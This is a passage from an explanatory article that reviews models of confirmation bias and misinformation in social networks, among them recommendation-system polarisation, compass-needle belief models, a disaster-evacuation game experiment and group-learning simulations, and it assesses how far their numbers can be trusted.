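Dandekar and colleagues used the same idea to study recommendation systems. In their model, every book is red or blue, and people can buy only what the system recommends. A biased reader whose books are 80% red accepts a red recommendation 80% of the time and a blue one 20% of the time. Two of the three systems they analysed recommend a book similar to a random one the reader owns. These systems push the biased reader further towards red, but not an unbiased one. For example, if 70% of the recommendations were red, about 90% of the books the biased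 reader accepted would be red.

The third system recommends the single most relevant book, which is a red one for anyone who owns more red books than blue, so it polarises even unbiased readers. This suggests that a person could drift towards one side's stories in a news feed because of her own bias, the feed's design or both, and that her reading history alone wouldn't show which.

They also modelled "surprising validators", people who resemble the reader but tell her something she doesn't expect. In this version, Anna weights a neighbour's opinion by how similar the neighbour seems to her, rather than weighing each point by whether she agrees with it. With b at 1 and the same two neighbours, she gives her friend a weight of 0.68 and Paul a weight of 0.32, and her opinion falls from 0.8 to 0.70, whereas with biased assimilation it stayed at 0.8. Because weighting by similarity is a form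 of averaging, it can't polarise a network. This fits the finding that corrections from a person's own side tend to work better, although the model was not designed to explain those experiments.

### When one side is right

In most of these models, 0 and 1 represent two sides of an argument, and neither is more correct than the other. To study misinformation, researchers need to add a correct answer that people could in principle discover.

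Adding true information to a network doesn't guarantee that the group finds the truth. *When facts fail* (2018) places Rabin and Schrag's reader, who sometimes misreads unwelcome evidence, in a network with unbiased people. The biased people distort the news they receive, but their neighbours can still persuade them. In *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022), some of the news that reaches the network is ambiguous. Biased people can reach only a left-slanted or a right-slanted consensus. The group fails to learn the truth in the long run even if people interpret the ambiguous news impartially.

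Niu (2026), in *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field*, found in a model that a group can stay wrong even when the facts are clear and constant. The model represents each person's opinion as a compass needle, with the truth at north. The facts, the person's initial opinion and her neighbours' opinions all pull on the needle. A person counts as misinformed if her needle points more south than north.

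Niu models a belief as a compass direction, with north as the truth. If the facts pull on a person more strongly than her starting opinion does, she ends up within 90 degrees of north when she is alone, unless she starts facing exactly south. For example, if the facts have a strength of 1 and her starting opinion has a strength of 0.75, someone who starts 150 degrees from north ends up about 47 degrees from it. Niu simulated twelve people with these strengths, eight of whom started out misinformed. All twelve ended up on the true side when alone, but two stayed wrong when he arranged them in a ring where each person also imitated two neighbours with a strength of 3.

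This happens even though Niu proved that there is always an arrangement in which everyone is on the right side, and that this arrangement is the best overall compromise between the facts, people's starting opinions and agreement with neighbours. The ring can get stuck before reaching it. Opinions may turn gradually from one person to the next all the way round, leaving everyone close to their neighbours. To correct themselves, the people facing south would then have to move away from their neighbours' opinions.

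How often this happens depends on how many people start out wrong. When each person had an even chance of starting out misinformed, two of eight simulated groups with the same strengths kept some errors. When the chance was only 10%, no group did, as long as the facts had a stronger pull than the starting opinions. Nobody becomes misinformed if nobody starts out that way, so imitation in this model preserves widespread errors but does not create them. Whether errors persist may also depend on the number of dimensions in which opinions can move, because a pattern that is stable when they can turn only within a flat plane can become unstable in three dimensions.

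The model uses no human data, but it shows how survey results could be misread. The two people who stay wrong seem to be resisting the facts, but each would have accepted them if left alone. A researcher who surveyed them could easily mistake their friends' influence for a personal wish to believe.

### Sources that are too far away

In Niu's model, facts influence everyone equally, but real people may not listen to a source that is far from their own views. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Abedinzadeh and Akyol, 2026) models a person whose friends influence her steadily, while an outside source, such as a news outlet, influences her less the further its position is from hers. Everyone also has an "innate" opinion that keeps pulling them back, and opinions on different subjects can affect each other.

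In the simplest case, when a person is at her innate opinion and the bias is at full strength, the source's first pull on her is proportional to

distance × (1 − distance)

A source pulls Anna most strongly when its position is 0.5 away from hers. A more distant source has less influence on her, and a closer one has less room to move her. If Anna is at 0.8, a fact-checker who says that the court story is false is 0.8 away and has a pull of 0.16. One who says that it is doubtful, at 0.3, has a pull of 0.25, so the less accurate message is more persuasive.

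Abedinzadeh and Akyol proved that if the bias is mild enough compared with people's openness to others, the group settles into the same final state whatever opinions it starts with, provided people's innate opinions stay the same. When influence has a sharp cut-off, as in bounded confidence, instead of fading gradually, a three-person example could cycle forever.

They illustrated the model with the friendships of 41 young women from a Scottish study of teenagers' lifestyles and looked for the messages about sport, alcohol, smoking and cannabis that would most reduce cannabis use.

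| Who hears the source | Best message found | Simulated change in average cannabis use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | +13.5% |
| Everyone, no confirmation bias | avoid all of it | −39.9% |
| Everyone, with confirmation bias | avoid cannabis and smoking, drink once or twice a year | −23.6% |
| Four of the 41, with confirmation bias | avoid cannabis, smoke occasionally, drink weekly | −8.9% |

In the model, confirmation bias changed both how much a source could achieve and what it should say. But the researchers switched the bias fully on or off rather than measuring it in these women, set people's openness by a rule of thumb, and say that the percentages are only illustrative. The study is also about behaviour, and a person can smoke cannabis without holding any false belief about it.

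### Zealous neighbours

*How neighbourhood ideology shapes misinformation belief in densely tied social networks* (Karimi, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2026) simulates the spread of a single false claim. Each person is unaware of the claim, believes it or debunks it, and unaware people become believers or debunkers through their neighbours' influence. The more ideological they are, the more they favour neighbours who believe a claim that suits their ideology. For example, a strong ideologue with one neighbour who believes a claim that strongly suits her ideology and one who debunks it has about a 36% chance of becoming a believer in the next round and a 14% chance of becoming a debunker. A moderate's chances are 26% and 24%. Believers sometimes check the claim and become debunkers, and anyone can forget about it.

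The researchers ran this on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users and on three artificial networks with about the same number of links. A person's own ideology had a strong effect in all four. In the Facebook network and the artificial network most like it, a person's friends tend to be friends with each other. Her neighbours' ideology mattered much more there than in the other two networks, and could matter as much as her own.

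The finding about dense networks is more interesting because the rules don't specify that neighbours' ideology matters, whereas they do make congenial claims win more believers. The effect probably arises because zealous neighbours are more likely to believe the claim, and in a tight group they can keep convincing anyone who has forgotten it. A limitation is that this part of the study used a claim that suited everybody, as if Democrats of varying zeal, with no Republican friends, were hearing a story against Trump.

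Friendships in that model never change, but in Malhotra's (2026) *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, people drop neighbours who differ from them and find more similar ones. They also share a stock of trust, which grows when people read credible news and shrinks when they read misinformation. When trust is low, credible news takes more effort to process. The speed at which trust recovered, relative to the speed at which misinformation damaged it, mostly determined whether the population ended up well informed, while homophily, the preference for similar neighbours, mostly determined whether it split into separate clusters. If that is right, persuading people to make friends across party lines would not by itself restore their trust in the news. The model has been tested only in simulations, though, so this is a hypothesis.

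### Competing messages, tested on people

One recent model does include a test on human participants. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (Krishna, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) examines a warning and a reassurance spreading through a network at the same time. In the model, people pick up messages from their neighbours but favour the reassuring one. They tend to keep quiet when their neighbours seem to disagree with them, which communication researchers call the "spiral of silence".

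The researchers compared the model with a game that 1,240 people played online in 54 networks. Each player began with $2 and had 75 seconds to decide whether to pay $1 to evacuate before a disaster that might not happen. Anyone who stayed and was hit by the disaster lost the $2. Players could send their neighbours a "Safe" or "Danger" signal, and earned ten cents for each group member who made the right choice. One player in each network knew whether the disaster was coming.

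Krishna and colleagues based the size of the bias on a separate group of 168 people who played alone. Among those with no inside information, 57.2% stayed put. The researchers therefore set the bias at 1.3, so a person with equal numbers of neighbours sending each message is 1.3 times as likely to accept the reassuring one as the other, and accepts it about 57% of the time.

This model is one of the few of its kind to take its bias from people's behaviour, but the 57.2% figure may not measure a bias. A lone player who evacuated was left with $1 for certain, while one who stayed was left with $2 or nothing. Staying was the better bet for anyone who thought a disaster less than 50% likely. Some of the 57.2% may have been optimists, and others may have made a sensible guess with no information, so this figure, too, doesn't distinguish wishful thinking from prior belief.

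The model's predictions of how fast signals spread and how many people ended up believing each one were mostly statistically indistinguishable from what players did. But in networks of ten people, it was wrong about how many believed "Safe" when a disaster was coming. The networks of ten had 12 sessions in each condition and the networks of 60 had only three, so the better fit in the larger networks may partly reflect a lack of data. The model also used the share of people who signalled at the start of these same sessions as an input.

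In a second test, 626 people in 40 groups played four rounds. The researchers tuned two more of the model's settings on one round of one version of the game and tested the model on the rest, where it again followed the players closely. Groups became more optimistic after rounds without a disaster, but only slightly less optimistic after repeated disasters.

They then simulated ways to help the true message spread in networks of 1,000 people facing a real danger. In sparse networks, about 43% of people ended up correctly informed when the first people to give the warning were chosen at random, 31% when they were the people most inclined to keep quiet, and 51% when they were the most outspoken. In dense networks, the corresponding figures were 38%, 24% and 53%. These results rest on an assumed distribution of reticence, not on how willing the players were to speak. The bias in the game was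 optimism about a disaster, not party loyalty, so the experiment can't show how partisan claims spread.

### When a little bias helps

A biased group may also learn better than an unbiased one. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, simulated people trying to find out which of two options, such as two treatments, is better. One works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, everyone tries the option they currently think is better 1,000 times and shares the results with the group.

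People who learn perfectly from every result sometimes still settle on the worse option. An unlucky run can make the better option look worse to the whole group at once. Everyone then stops trying it, so nobody discovers the mistake.

In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, people with confirmation bias sometimes reject other members' results. They accept a result with probability λ^t, where λ is how probable the result seemed to them beforehand and t is the strength of the bias. As t rose from 0 to 0.75, groups more often settled on the better option. Those who favoured it were slower to give it up after bad results, so the group tested both options for longer. Because biased groups took longer to settle, a group that needs a decent decision soon may do better with less bias.

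The benefit may come more from rejecting other people's results than from favouring one's own view. When someone tries an option 1,000 times, even the most likely exact number of successes has only about a 2.5% chance of occurring. So with t at 0.25, a person accepts no more than about 40% of other people's results, even when they match what she expected. If she is fairly sure that an option works half the time, she accepts a result of 470 successes about 25% of the time. She does favour results she expects, but much of her bias is a general reluctance to accept other people's findings. Gabriel and O'Connor note that groups that communicate less also tend to learn better in models of this kind.

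This person would be just as reluctant to accept a surprisingly good result, since she only considers how unlikely it is. She has a confirmation bias but doesn't want either option to win, and it isn't clear that partisans would help a group in the same way. In an earlier study, Gabriel and O'Connor modeled a stronger version of the bias, in which people reject unlikely results outright, and found that groups could split permanently into two camps.

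The philosopher Kevin Zollman has also simulated communities of biased scientists that outperform unbiased ones. According to LSE's summary of a talk he gave, small changes in the social structure of such communities can take their performance from excellent to abysmal.

The result is hard to apply to the court story. Everyone in these simulations runs honest tests and reports the results accurately, and the two options are so close that mistakes come from bad luck. Most people who share political news run no tests, and some of what they pass on is invented. The stubbornness that helps people keep a true belief through a run of bad luck would help them just as much to keep a false one after a fact-check.

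### How far to trust the numbers

These models differ most in how their authors chose the strength of the bias and whether they compared the results with real people.

| Model | Where the strength of the bias comes from | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Dandekar and colleagues | Any value, with proofs for each range | Reproduces the hardening in the death penalty experiment |
| Niu | No bias in reading evidence, and a range of strengths for imitation | None |
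| Abedinzadeh and Akyol | Fully on or fully off | Real friendships, but no test of the predictions |
| Karimi and colleagues | Assumed, with other settings chosen to avoid trivial outcomes | Real Facebook links, but no data on beliefs |
| Gabriel and O'Connor | A range from 0 to 0.75 | None |
| Krishna and colleagues | The choices of people who played alone | Two online experiments |

A model with an assumed bias can show that an outcome is possible, such as a group staying wrong when each member alone would have corrected themselves, but not how common it is. Small changes in the assumed bias can also change the outcome completely. In the two-camp model, for example, a bias just below 1 leaves the camps in stable disagreement, while a bias of exactly 1 sends them to opposite extremes.

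The experiments in earlier sections can't show whether b is above or below 1 for real people. In the formula, someone who hears equal support for both sides becomes more extreme if b is above 1, becomes more moderate if it is below 1, and doesn't change if it is 1. Bardolph and Coulson's students, whose opinions hardly changed on average after a mixture of arguments, behaved as if b were about 1. The participants in the death penalty experiment, who said their views had hardened, behaved as if b were higher.

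Field experiments on social media have tested a simpler prediction of DeGroot's model, that hearing more from the other side brings people's opinions closer together. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats changed little. The Facebook experiment described earlier, which cut people's exposure to like-minded posts, didn't measurably change their opinions.

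Simple averaging fits neither result well, and biased assimilation doesn't fully explain Bail and colleagues' result. In the biased assimilation formula, a purely one-sided opposing message still moves a person slightly towards it, however little weight she gives it. Her view can harden only if the messages include some support for her side. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that some later models add a separate backfire mechanism to biased assimilation. That would reproduce the Republicans' reaction, but backfires were rare in the correction experiments, so a model that makes them routine would probably be wrong about most people.
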